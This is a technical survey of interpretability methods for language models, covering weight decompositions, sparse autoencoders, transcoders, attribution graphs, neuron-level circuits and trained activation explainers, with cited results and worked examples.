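Each term in the singular value decomposition of W is a rank-one matrix. It takes the input's component along v_i, scales it by σ_i, and outputs the result along u_i. The decomposition requires no training, and if W writes to the residual stream, the unembedding matrix W_U can convert each u_i into a list of tokens. Beren Millidge and Sid Black reported in 2022 that the singular vectors of attention and MLP matrices are highly interpretable. Elhelo and Geva object that Millidge and Black's analysis doesn't account for which inputs lead to which outputs.

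A deeper problem is that SVD requires its directions to be at right angles, and superposition implies that a model's directions often aren't. Suppose a matrix W performs two operations of equal strength. It reads along unit vectors a and b, whose overlap a·b is 0.1, and writes along perpendicular unit vectors p and q, so W = p aᵀ + q bᵀ. The SVD's read directions are the eigenvectors of WᵀW = a aᵀ + b bᵀ, which are a + b and a − b. The corresponding write directions are p + q and p − q. Even this slight overlap makes SVD return two even mixtures of the real operations, and the token list for p + q would combine two unrelated concepts. SVD also can't return more terms than the rank of the matrix, even if the model has packed more operations into it.

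### Changing the model so that its weights are readable

MLP layers are harder to analyse than attention heads because of the nonlinear function between W_1 and W_2. If that function sets negative numbers to zero, each input turns some neurons off, and the layer acts as a single matrix determined by the neurons that stay on. A layer with 3,072 neurons has up to 2^3072 possible sets of active neurons, each with its own matrix, so no single matrix describes the whole layer the way W_O W_V describes what a head moves.

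Pearce and colleagues avoid the problem by using a different kind of layer. In a bilinear MLP, neuron k computes two weighted sums of its input and multiplies them, (p_k·h)(q_k·h), with no other nonlinear function. If c_k is how strongly neuron k writes along some output direction, the layer's total output in that direction is

c_1 (p_1·h)(q_1·h) + c_2 (p_2·h)(q_2·h) + … = hᵀ Q h

The matrix Q, which comes from the weights alone, lists how every pair of input coordinates interacts. Only its symmetric part affects the result, and a symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors r_i with real eigenvalues λ_i, so that

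hᵀ Q h = λ_1 (r_1·h)² + λ_2 (r_2·h)² + …

This expression is exact for every possible input. As an example, let n measure whether the current word is a negation and s whether the model expects a negative word next. A layer that should respond only when both are present can compute their product:

ns = ¼(n + s)² − ¼(n − s)²

It has one positive and one negative eigenvalue, and if n or s is zero, the two terms cancel. Pearce and colleagues found a circuit of this kind in a six-layer language model trained on children's stories. The circuit responds to words such as "not" and "never" and raises the probability of "good" or "safe" when the model would otherwise have predicted something bad. Its two largest eigenvalues in magnitude were 0.62 and −0.66, and those two terms alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the circuit's actual output. Pearce and colleagues chose this example by hand, but in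 a wider check on three models, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features at positions where the feature was active.

In image networks, the eigenvectors were clear enough to reveal overfitting. In networks trained on handwritten digits without regularisation, some eigenvectors picked out stray pixels near the edge of the image. Without training anything or running the network, Pearce and colleagues used these eigenvectors to design patterns that made it misclassify digits.

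The exact formula is only available for models with bilinear layers, so someone has to train such a model. Using these layers seems to hurt performance little, since Pearce and colleagues measured the same loss as with a standard design for the same training time. The researcher also has to supply the output direction, which is a bigger limitation. In a shallow network, this direction can be the row of the final matrix for a class or token. For the language models, Pearce and colleagues took the directions from trained sparse autoencoders, so those explanations depend partly on a sample of text as well as on the weights.

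Another approach is to train a model with so few nonzero weights that researchers can examine them one at a time. Gao and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model trained on Python code, in which about 99 per cent of the weights are zero. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether each remaining weight has a role that can be described. They set one MLP weight to zero, ran the model on a body of text, and collected the places where its predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs, each a candidate rule for when the weight matters. One program might check whether a word follows a quotation mark.

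To test a rule, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. A good rule had to undo at least 75 per cent of the damage. Keeping the weight only where the rule did *not* apply had to undo at most 25 per cent, and the rule could cover no more than half of all positions. The researchers then repeated the test on ten samples of new text. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed:

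| Model | On the original text | Reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories, same architecture | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0 | 0.4 |

Sparse training helps, most clearly when the two story models are compared. In the dense models, the language model found a convincing rule for about one in eight weights, but nearly all of these rules failed on new text. Even in the best model, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what the weight helps to compute, and researchers need text to find the rule.

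### Splitting the weights into learned parts

Researchers use parameter decomposition to look for readable parts in models that nobody designed to be readable. Like SVD, it splits each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one parts, W ≈ u_1 v_1ᵀ + u_2 v_2ᵀ + …, but the parts need not be perpendicular and there can be more of them than the rank of the matrix. The parts are learned through training, so the result is a trained explanation, but they must add up to the original weights, a constraint that probes and sparse autoencoders don't have.

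The method of Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, learns two things: the parts, and a small network for each part that estimates its importance g_c on a given input, from 0 to 1. The training procedure weakens each part by a random amount, which can be large only if the part is unimportant:

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c, with r_c drawn at random between 0 and 1

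W′ = m_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + m_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

A part with g_c = 1 stays intact, while a part with g_c = 0 may end up at any strength from nothing to full. The complete objective is

L = L_sum + β_1 L_output + β_2 L_layer + β_3 Σ |g_c|^p

L_sum is the squared difference between W and the sum of the parts. L_output measures how much the model's output changes when W′ replaces W in every layer, and L_layer does the same for one layer at a time. The last term pushes the importance values towards zero. Together, the terms favour parts that add up to the original weights, with as few parts as possible needed for any one input.

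Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose workings they knew. One network represented five features in two dimensions, like the network in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The correct decomposition has five parts, one for each feature, but SVD could give at most two because the matrix has rank two. Of the 20 parts available to the method, five matched the columns of the matrix almost perfectly, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing.

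### Does the constraint prevent invented structure?

Requiring the parts to add up to the weights is not enough, because adding an invented part A and a second part −A leaves the sum unchanged. The random weakening discourages this. If the method marks both parts as unimportant, A may be weakened to 0.9 of its strength and −A to 0.2, which leaves 0.7A in the model and disturbs the output. The pair leaves the output undisturbed only if the method marks both parts as important, which is also penalised, or if A has no effect anyway.

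Two methods that both require their parts to add up to the weights can still divide the same network differently, as they did on a toy network with 50 neurons that computes functions of 100 input features. The earlier method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, split the output matrix into 100 parts, roughly one per feature. Stochastic parameter decomposition found what Bushnaq and colleagues interpret as a single mechanism of rank 50. They attribute the earlier result to a badly chosen setting. Their own method also produces about 100 parts if β_3 is too high, but the output error then rises, which reveals the mistake. The rank-50 mechanism points to another limit, because the objective doesn't determine how to divide operations that are always active together.

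No condition ties the importance estimates to the weights, so they are less constrained than the parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added a harder test called adversarial ablation. Besides weakening parts at random, training searches for the combination of weakened parts that damages the output most. They applied the method, VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out its embedding and unembedding matrices. About 10,000 parts remained after training, and the model needs an average of 205 of them at each token position.

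One prompt from that model shows why adversarial ablation matters. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A search without adversarial ablation for the smallest set of parts that would produce "her" found six. Some carried information about gender from "princess", and others responded to the verb. With only those six marked as important, the probability rose to 0.895, so the explanation looked complete. But when the other parts were weakened by adversarially chosen amounts, the probability fell below 0.0005. A set of 150 parts chosen with adversarial ablation kept it at 0.443. The six parts were real pieces of the model's weights and offered a plausible explanation, but they left out most of what the prediction depended on.

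There is good evidence that VPD does not add parts just to fit the data. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000, whereas the number in use in transcoders grew with dictionary size. VPD also found mechanisms that span several attention heads, which analysing W_Qᵀ W_K one head at a time would split up. For example, removing one part of a query matrix reduced attention to recent tokens in every head in that layer that had attended to them.

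The decomposition is still only approximately faithful. Keeping only the important parts raised the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The model had about that loss after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. The output was reasonably robust to 20 steps of adversarial search but broke down at 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, so it is unclear how much robustness is enough.

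### From small models to larger ones

VPD's developers announced it in a post that called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" (also carried by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular), 2026). Another group's results are less encouraging. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) used VPD to split one weight matrix in each of three models into parts. They then gave a language model four passages that activated one part and a fifth that activated a different part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The language model was right 37 per cent of the time for parts from GPT-2 small, but only 20 per cent for Gemma-2-2B and 22 per cent for Qwen-3-8B.

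Cao and colleagues propose a method that relies more on activations. A trained encoder turns a residual-stream activation x into a sparse code s, with about 32 nonzero entries per token on average. Each entry switches one rank-one part on or off. Training minimises

‖W h − Σ u_c (v_c·h)‖² + λ ‖x − D(s)‖²

where h is the input to the matrix W, the sum runs over the parts that are switched on, and D is a decoder that reconstructs x from the code. The first term makes the parts reproduce the matrix's output directly, so the training signal doesn't have to pass back through all the later layers. The second ties each part to a feature of the activations that it reads or writes. Without the second term, and with each part reading along the same direction that switches it on, the method reduces to a transcoder.

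Cao and colleagues' method scored 62 per cent on Gemma and 57 per cent on Qwen in the odd-one-out test. A transcoder fitted in the same framework scored 29 and 60 per cent. Cao and colleagues also deleted parts from the weights and measured how narrowly the change affected a chosen feature. On Qwen, deletions with their method were 6.7 times as well targeted as random ones, compared with 2.5 times for the transcoder and 0.9 times for VPD. On Gemma, the transcoder's deletions were better targeted than theirs.

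Achieving these gains meant giving up the original argument for studying weights, because the parts no longer have to add up to W. They only have to approximate its behaviour on activations from the training text, and they may behave differently from the model on other inputs. The odd-one-out test can't detect this, because it measures whether a part's examples are coherent, not whether the model uses that part in its computation. When Cao and colleagues restored the sum condition in the transcoder version, the results generally got worse.

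GPT-2 small, from 2019, appears to be the largest language model that anyone has fully decomposed this way. Cao and colleagues split all 72 of its attention and MLP matrices into 442,368 parts. They examined how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where it has to avoid repeating "John". An earlier study had identified a head that helps to suppress the repeated name. Deleting one query part and one key part from that head's weights largely removed the attention pattern responsible. They decomposed only one attention matrix from the far larger Qwen-3-8B.

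## The case for learning a dictionary of features

A model's design determines its tokens and neurons, but researchers who train dictionaries argue that the model's concepts need not match either. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59, part of its computation responds to one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. No token has that meaning, so no readout through W_U could describe it.

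Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. *Sparse Feature Circuits* describes both neurons and attention heads as hard to interpret for this reason. Polysemanticity is usually explained by superposition. If neither tokens nor neurons are the right units, researchers have to find the units from data.

Defenders of this approach also argue that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has no labels from which to learn a task, whereas a probe trained on sums can learn to add. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, noted that SAE training does not emphasise any particular task.

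### How a sparse autoencoder works

Dictionary learning is older than language models, and Barez and colleagues trace SAEs back to decades of work on sparse coding. The version that Cunningham and colleagues used in 2023 is one of the simplest. Its encoder turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths:

c = ReLU(M h + b)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each row of M is a direction f_i of length one, and these directions are the dictionary's features. The decoder adds them up again, each multiplied by its strength:

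ĥ = c_1 f_1 + c_2 f_2 + …

Training adjusts M and b to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + α (c_1 + c_2 + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate copies, and the second penalises using many features or large strengths. The directions must have length one because the SAE could otherwise reduce the second term by making every direction longer and every strength smaller.

Suppose that a model stores three concepts in two dimensions: apostrophes along (1, 0), legal terms along (−0.5, 0.87) and the number 5 along (−0.5, −0.87). A single coordinate is then polysemantic, because the first number is −1 both for a legal term at strength 2 and for the number 5 at strength 2. If the SAE has found the three directions, with b = 0 and α = 0.1, it gives these results:

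| Content of the activation | h | M h | c | ĥ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apostrophe, strength 3 | (3, 0) | 3, −1.5, −1.5 | 3, 0, 0 | (3, 0) | 0.30 |
| Legal term, strength 2 | (−1, 1.73) | −1, 2, −1 | 0, 2, 0 | (−1, 1.73) | 0.20 |
| Both | (2, 1.73) | 2, 0.5, −2.5 | 2, 0.5, 0 | (1.75, 0.43) | 2.00 |

When only one of the three concepts is present, ReLU removes the interference from the other two and the copy is exact. The copy is poor when two are present, because they interfere with each other, so the method relies on concepts being rare enough that few overlapping ones occur together.

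The sparsity term is the outside assumption that selects one of the many possible decompositions of a vector. It also pushes strengths slightly below their true values during training. In the first row, for example, lowering the strength from 3 to 2.95 would add 0.0025 to the copying error but reduce the penalty by 0.005. Later dictionaries often use other rules, such as TopK, which keeps only the k largest strengths, or JumpReLU, which leaves strengths above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

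A more serious side effect is that an SAE, even without a labelled task, can learn which things tend to occur together in the text, which weakens the argument from missing labels. In the third row, the true strengths add up to 5, but the vector's length is only 2.65. If apostrophes and legal terms usually occurred together in this ratio, one feature pointing along the combined vector would incur a smaller sparsity penalty than two separate ones. The SAE would then represent the model's two concepts as one.

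There is statistical evidence that the directions a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds are better than arbitrary ones. According to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), activations compress more efficiently when they are assumed to be sparse in an SAE's directions than in random directions with matching statistics. SAEs also outperform principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. Cunningham and colleagues added a causal test using sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", which the model must complete with the other person's name. They replaced feature strengths with those from a sentence containing a different name. This shifted the prediction to the new name in fewer steps with SAE features than with PCA components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity term had no such advantage.

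### Naming features from text

Training produces directions without names. To name a feature, researchers run the target model on a large body of text, collect the passages where the feature is most active, and look for what they have in common. Cunningham and colleagues automated this with a method from OpenAI. GPT-4 described the pattern in some passages, and a language model then used only the description to predict the feature's strength in others. The correlation between predicted and actual strengths is the feature's score. These were the first five features in one dictionary:

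| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

On average, SAE features scored well above single coordinates, random directions and PCA components in the early layers. The advantage shrank with depth and was minimal in the last layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that automatic naming may work less well there, because features in late layers are often easiest to explain by their effect on the output.

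A feature's name can be more informative when researchers also test how the feature affects the model's output. For example, one feature in the dictionary was active almost only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the score of "s" as the next token. The name "apostrophe" was still too broad, since the dictionary had other features for the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't".

A feature's name can be wrong even when its passages look clear. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined passages for a feature that responds to addends ending in 6 and 9, and at first thought it represented a sum ending in 5. They found the mistake by checking the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. No such complete check exists for a feature that seems to represent refusal. Ameisen and colleagues also looked for a "say *during*" feature, using twelve prompts that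 Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with that word, but no feature was active on all twelve. Larger dictionaries divided such cases among narrower features.

### From copying activations to imitating a layer

SAEs don't show how an MLP layer turns one set of features into another. A feature typically involves many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so the link between two features changes with the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one prompt. From that prompt alone, a researcher can't tell whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

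Their answer was to train a substitute for the layer. A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input and has to produce the MLP's output:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

TC(h) = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖² + λ (z_1 + z_2 + …)

After training, researchers can remove the MLP, put the transcoder in its place, and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. Let d_i be the vector that feature i writes to the residual stream (a column of W_dec) and e_j the vector with which feature j in a later transcoder reads from it (a row of W_enc). The direct contribution of i to j at the same token is

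z_i × (d_i · e_j)

Only the first factor, the earlier feature's strength, depends on the prompt. If d_i · e_j is 0.4, the surname feature adds 2 to the later feature's input when its strength is 5, and 0.4 when its strength is 1. Researchers can calculate d_i · e_j for every pair of features without running the model. They can also multiply e_j by the embedding matrix to see which tokens would activate a feature directly. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski".

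Like the target model's own weights, these fixed connections don't show which connections the model uses. Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature for saying the name of a game, and many were to unrelated features. Two features can have a strong connection without ever being active together. Filtering out such pairs requires statistics from text.

Transcoders seem no less readable than SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 features of each kind from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared the two in an image-generating model, training both identically except for the objective. At equal sparsity, the transcoders' errors were similar or slightly smaller in all six settings.

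However, the argument from missing labels is weaker for transcoders. If an MLP adds two numbers, a transcoder has to learn to produce the same results, but nothing in its loss requires it to compute them the same way.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues used transcoders to draw the steps from prompt to output as a graph. In their version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

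ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ a_1 + D_2→ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here a_k is the list of feature strengths at layer k, D_k→ℓ is the matrix through which those features write to layer ℓ, and ŷ_ℓ is the estimate of that layer's MLP output. Training minimises the squared errors of all layers together, plus a sparsity penalty. The cross-layer design is meant to shorten the graphs. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven features that all meant Copenhagen, and the cross-layer version reduced this chain to features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the original model may build up the concept step by step, in which case the shorter graph is wrong.

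Replacing every MLP gives a model made of named parts, but not an accurate one. In an 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of prompts. (The test excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80 per cent confident.)

To study one prompt, researchers therefore correct the replacement model's errors. They fix the attention weights and the norm's scaling at their values from the original run, and add to each layer whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The direct effect of an active feature s on a later feature t is then A = a_s w, where a_s is the strength of s and w is the total weight of the direct routes from s to t, including those through attention heads. Each effect is an edge in a graph, and the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold, apart from constant terms. A graph can have millions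 of edges, so researchers prune all but the most influential.

The graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku has parallel paths. One works out the last digit, using the feature for addends ending in 6 and 9. Others estimate the size of the total, and the results combine into 95. A causal test on the stored sum alone could not have revealed these paths. Ameisen and colleagues checked the graph by reversing the sign of the features for a number ending in 6. The model answered 98, as if it had kept the estimate but worked out the last digit from 9 + 9. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92.

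In a broader test, the researchers removed individual features from the original model and compared the effects on later features with the graphs' predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is substantial support for the graphs as a source of hypotheses. The more detailed case studies were a less demanding test, because they usually changed whole groups of features and the researchers chose the range of layers that produced the largest effect.

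### What the error terms hide

The repaired replacement always gives exactly the original model's output on the prompt, even with a random dictionary, because the correction makes up for whatever the dictionary misses. Matching the output is therefore not evidence that the features are good. In the graph, the correction appears as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so a path can't be traced back past one.

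The errors are sizeable. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and it still left a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. Another measure is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. In one example from the 18-layer model, this share was 61 per cent for the cross-layer transcoder and 37 per cent for ordinary transcoders.

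Errors also tend to be worst on unusual inputs, which are often the ones a safety researcher cares about. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what led to the refusal.

When the model is asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answers B. The graph traces this answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)". Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph also leaves out how the model used attention to find the correct option.

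Learned features can still help with such cases if researchers analyse attention separately. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined 129 two-option questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered perfectly. When the user first stated a harmful purpose, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about chance. The researchers found that features for harm and refusal together reduced attention to the correct answer. Pushing one refusal feature in the opposite direction raised accuracy to 93 per cent. It would be hard to choose a token or neuron in advance that represented this effect.

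Complete decomposition is no longer the main goal at Anthropic. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the interpretability team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year, towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months.

### Tracing circuits through neurons

The case for dictionaries assumes that neurons are poor units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons were wrong to treat the coordinates of an MLP's output, after multiplication by W_2, as neurons. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately before that multiplication, which favors representing concepts in individual neurons but not in individual output coordinates.

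They compared the options on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons. The prompts followed four templates, such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each template, 300 pairs of singular and plural prompts served to select a circuit, and 40 more to test it. The test sets every unit outside the circuit to its average activation and measures m, the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one:

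faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

In the "nothing" baseline, every unit is set to its average. If m is 4 for the full model, 0 for this baseline and 3.8 for the circuit, faithfulness is 3.8/4 = 0.95. A second measure, completeness, is calculated with the circuit removed and the rest of the model kept, and should be close to 0.

Circuits of real neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates with the same performance. They were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features until the researchers also changed how they selected units. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages derivatives over several intermediate activations. Their alternative, RelP, needs one pass backwards through the model. It treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant, namely the factor that the step applied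 on that prompt, and scores a neuron by

(its activation on the prompt − its activation on the paired prompt) × (derivative of m)

With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons were almost perfectly faithful and complete, matching the SAE circuits. The comparison was fair to the SAEs because their circuits could include the error term as a node. Neurons also came close to SAE features in two Gemma 2 models.

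Arora and colleagues then repeated a case study that Anthropic had done with cross-layer transcoders. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. RelP selected 257 neurons, and the researchers hand-picked 23 of them for their meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

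These results refute the claim that researchers need a learned dictionary to find small circuits. They are weaker evidence that neurons are interpretable. The explanation used fewer than one in ten of the selected neurons, and Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The explanation also relied on training, because a language model wrote the neuron descriptions and a second model, fine-tuned to predict neuron activations, chose the best of 20 candidates for each neuron. The results also apply only to MLPs. The residual stream has no nonlinear function that would favour individual coordinates, so the original argument for dictionaries still holds there.

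### What transcoders add to neurons

Supporters of learned features had already compared them with neurons. Ameisen and colleagues set all weakly active neurons to zero and found that both kinds of transcoder did much better than the remaining neurons on reconstruction and interpretability. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison only filters neurons by activation and doesn't test what the same tracing method would find using neurons throughout.

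The most direct comparison so far supports parts of both positions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) keeps only the most active neurons at each token, typically about 50, and compares them with 13 openly available transcoders. In the models it studies, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the paper counts each sign as a separate unit.

Without correction, the selected neurons were a poor substitute for the layer, as Ameisen and colleagues had found. After the researchers trained a linear map to correct the neurons' combined output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders, although the reconstruction was still worse. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture doesn't affect the model's behaviour. That may be so, but the corrected neurons may also have done better because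 the map's training directly rewarded accurate predictions, which the standard transcoder loss doesn't do. Adding a trained map also means that the explanation is no longer built only from the model's weights.

More surprisingly, they found that many transcoder features are neurons. They counted a feature as a neuron feature if its reading and writing vectors both closely matched those of one neuron. Neuron features made up 58 to 83 per cent of feature activations in the late layers of Gemma 3 models, with the highest share in the largest model, but were rare in early layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of neuron features that matched a known set of addition neurons cut accuracy on addition from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent.

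Neuron features are also the most reliable part of a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. Of 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. With a million features, the number of matches rose only to 22,000, about the same as the layer's 20,480 neuron units. This suggests that, at least in late MLP layers, many of the features that training reliably finds were already in the weights.

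The strongest evidence that transcoders offer something neurons don't comes from narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and searched for the unit that best detected each one. For transcoders, the passage that most strongly activated the unit contained the phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. Neurons were about as consistent as transcoder features when highly active, but less consistent at lower activations.

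A dictionary can help when individual neurons respond to more than one thing. In the layer Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, Gemma 3 4B has no neuron for "red". When it translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three neurons that each respond to other things too, while the transcoder has features that combine two to four neurons and respond specifically to red. The researchers regard this as preliminary evidence of real polysemanticity that a transcoder can resolve, but they are unsure how far the model itself represents such features.

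## The case for training language models to describe activations

A dictionary feature represents a single concept, such as red, and someone still has to name it. Much of what a model represents takes a whole sentence to state, for example that the user seems to be a native Russian speaker, or that the next line of a poem should end in "rabbit". A ranked list of tokens or features can contain all the right parts without showing how they fit together, so a reader who sees "dog", "man" and "bite" can't tell who bit whom.

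The main argument for language-model explainers is that they answer in free text. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) objects that most interpretability methods produce circuits, vectors or scalars, which people can't read directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) adds that lenses and sparse autoencoders can only combine items from a fixed vocabulary of tokens or features. A language model might also read information that activations store nonlinearly, which a linear probe would miss.

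A second argument for training is that it can teach a copy of the target model to read activations as input. Untrained patching already gets free text out of a model, but it puts a middle-layer activation where the model expects a token embedding, and the model has never processed such an input. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from an unmodified copy of the target model, the copy wrote nonsense.

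### Questions with known answers

To train an explainer on questions and answers, researchers need activations whose contents they know. Pan and colleagues get them by giving the target model a hidden instruction before an ordinary prompt, as in "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" The model replies "It be blue, matey", and the researchers save its activations. The explainer, which starts as a copy of the target model, receives these activations in place of token embeddings, along with a question such as "How will the assistant speak?" The instruction fixes the answer, "Like a pirate", and training minimises

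−log p(answer | activations, question)

In the 2026 version of their paper, Pan and colleagues report that explainers trained on a simple version of this dataset often failed to generalise. One danger was that an activation at the word "pirate" still contains much of that word's embedding, so the explainer can find the answer there without learning anything about how the model will behave. The researchers therefore left out the instruction's activations in some training examples, so that the explainer could learn about the pirate only from what attention heads had carried to later tokens.

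OpenAI's o1-preview generated the dataset of 16,732 examples. About half of its instructions supply a piece of information, and the rest set a goal or a persona. For Llama-3-8B, the researchers read activations from layer 15 and inserted them at layer 0, which gives the explainer as many layers as possible to process them.

In one test, the explainer had to identify a famous person whom the target model was playing. None of these people appeared in the explainer's training data. The explainer received only the activations at the user's messages, whereas GPT-4 could read the whole conversation, including the replies. On a list of 25 scientists, the explainer was 18.7 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4 and 77.3 points more accurate than SelfIE, which reads activations without training. Accuracy on the scientists was 92 per cent when an 8-billion-parameter Llama served as both target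 and explainer, but 12 per cent with the 1-billion-parameter version.

A second test used activations from phrases that mention a subject, such as "the World Cup winner Italy", and asked for a related fact. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Fact requested | Linear probe | Patchscopes | Trained explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 17.7 | 24.3 | 86.9 |
| Country of a food | 5.1 | 36.2 | 68.9 |
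| Position of an athlete | 75.9 | 51.0 | 65.2 |
| Sport of an athlete | 53.8 | 28.9 | 90.4 |
| Company behind a product | 58.9 | 28.0 | 71.5 |
| Constellation of a star | 17.5 | 24.6 | 39.2 |

The explainer had seen none of these questions in training, while each probe had training data for its own task. The comparison is loose, though, because Pan and colleagues copied the probe figures from the Patchscopes paper instead of training new probes. They credit the explainer's success on new questions to its general command of language. As with patching, a correct answer of "euro" doesn't show whether the activation contained the euro or only Italy, with the explainer supplying the currency from memory. This is less of a problem for the persona test, because the explainer couldn't have learned in training which scientist the researchers chose.

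Pan and colleagues also used the explainer to change the target model's behaviour. They fixed a question and the answer they wanted, calculated how the activations would have to change to make that answer more likely, and trained the target model's weights to produce that change. After they chose an answer about loving the Golden Gate Bridge, Llama-3-8B mentioned the bridge in replies about recipes and the colour of the sky. The explainer's answers therefore depend at least partly on directions in the activations that the target model also uses, though the evidence is a handful of selected replies.

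### Activation oracles

Pan and colleagues trained their explainer on a narrow set of situations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried to train explainers that could answer almost any question about an activation, including questions unlike those in the training data. They call these explainers activation oracles and built them for three open-weight models and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

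For the open-weight models, they used about a million training examples of three kinds:

| Task | Examples | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a hidden instruction | 64,000 | The LatentQA dataset |
| Yes/no questions, such as whether a statement is true or a review is positive | 336,000 | Labels from seven existing datasets |
| Predicting the text just before or after the activations | 600,000 | The text itself |

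The last task needs no labels, so researchers can make as much training data as they like from ordinary text. The activations come from layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the target model, and include both single activations and sequences.

An oracle's prompt contains the layer number, one placeholder token for each activation, and the question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation v to the oracle's own vector h at the matching placeholder:

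h′ = h + ‖h‖ (v / ‖v‖)

Scaling v to the length of h gives the two vectors equal weight. An oracle can therefore accept activations from any layer, or the difference between two activations, without separate calibration. But it can't learn anything from an activation's length, because the scaling discards it. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing h with the activation, as in LatentQA, but training then made the vectors at the placeholders up to 100,000 times larger.

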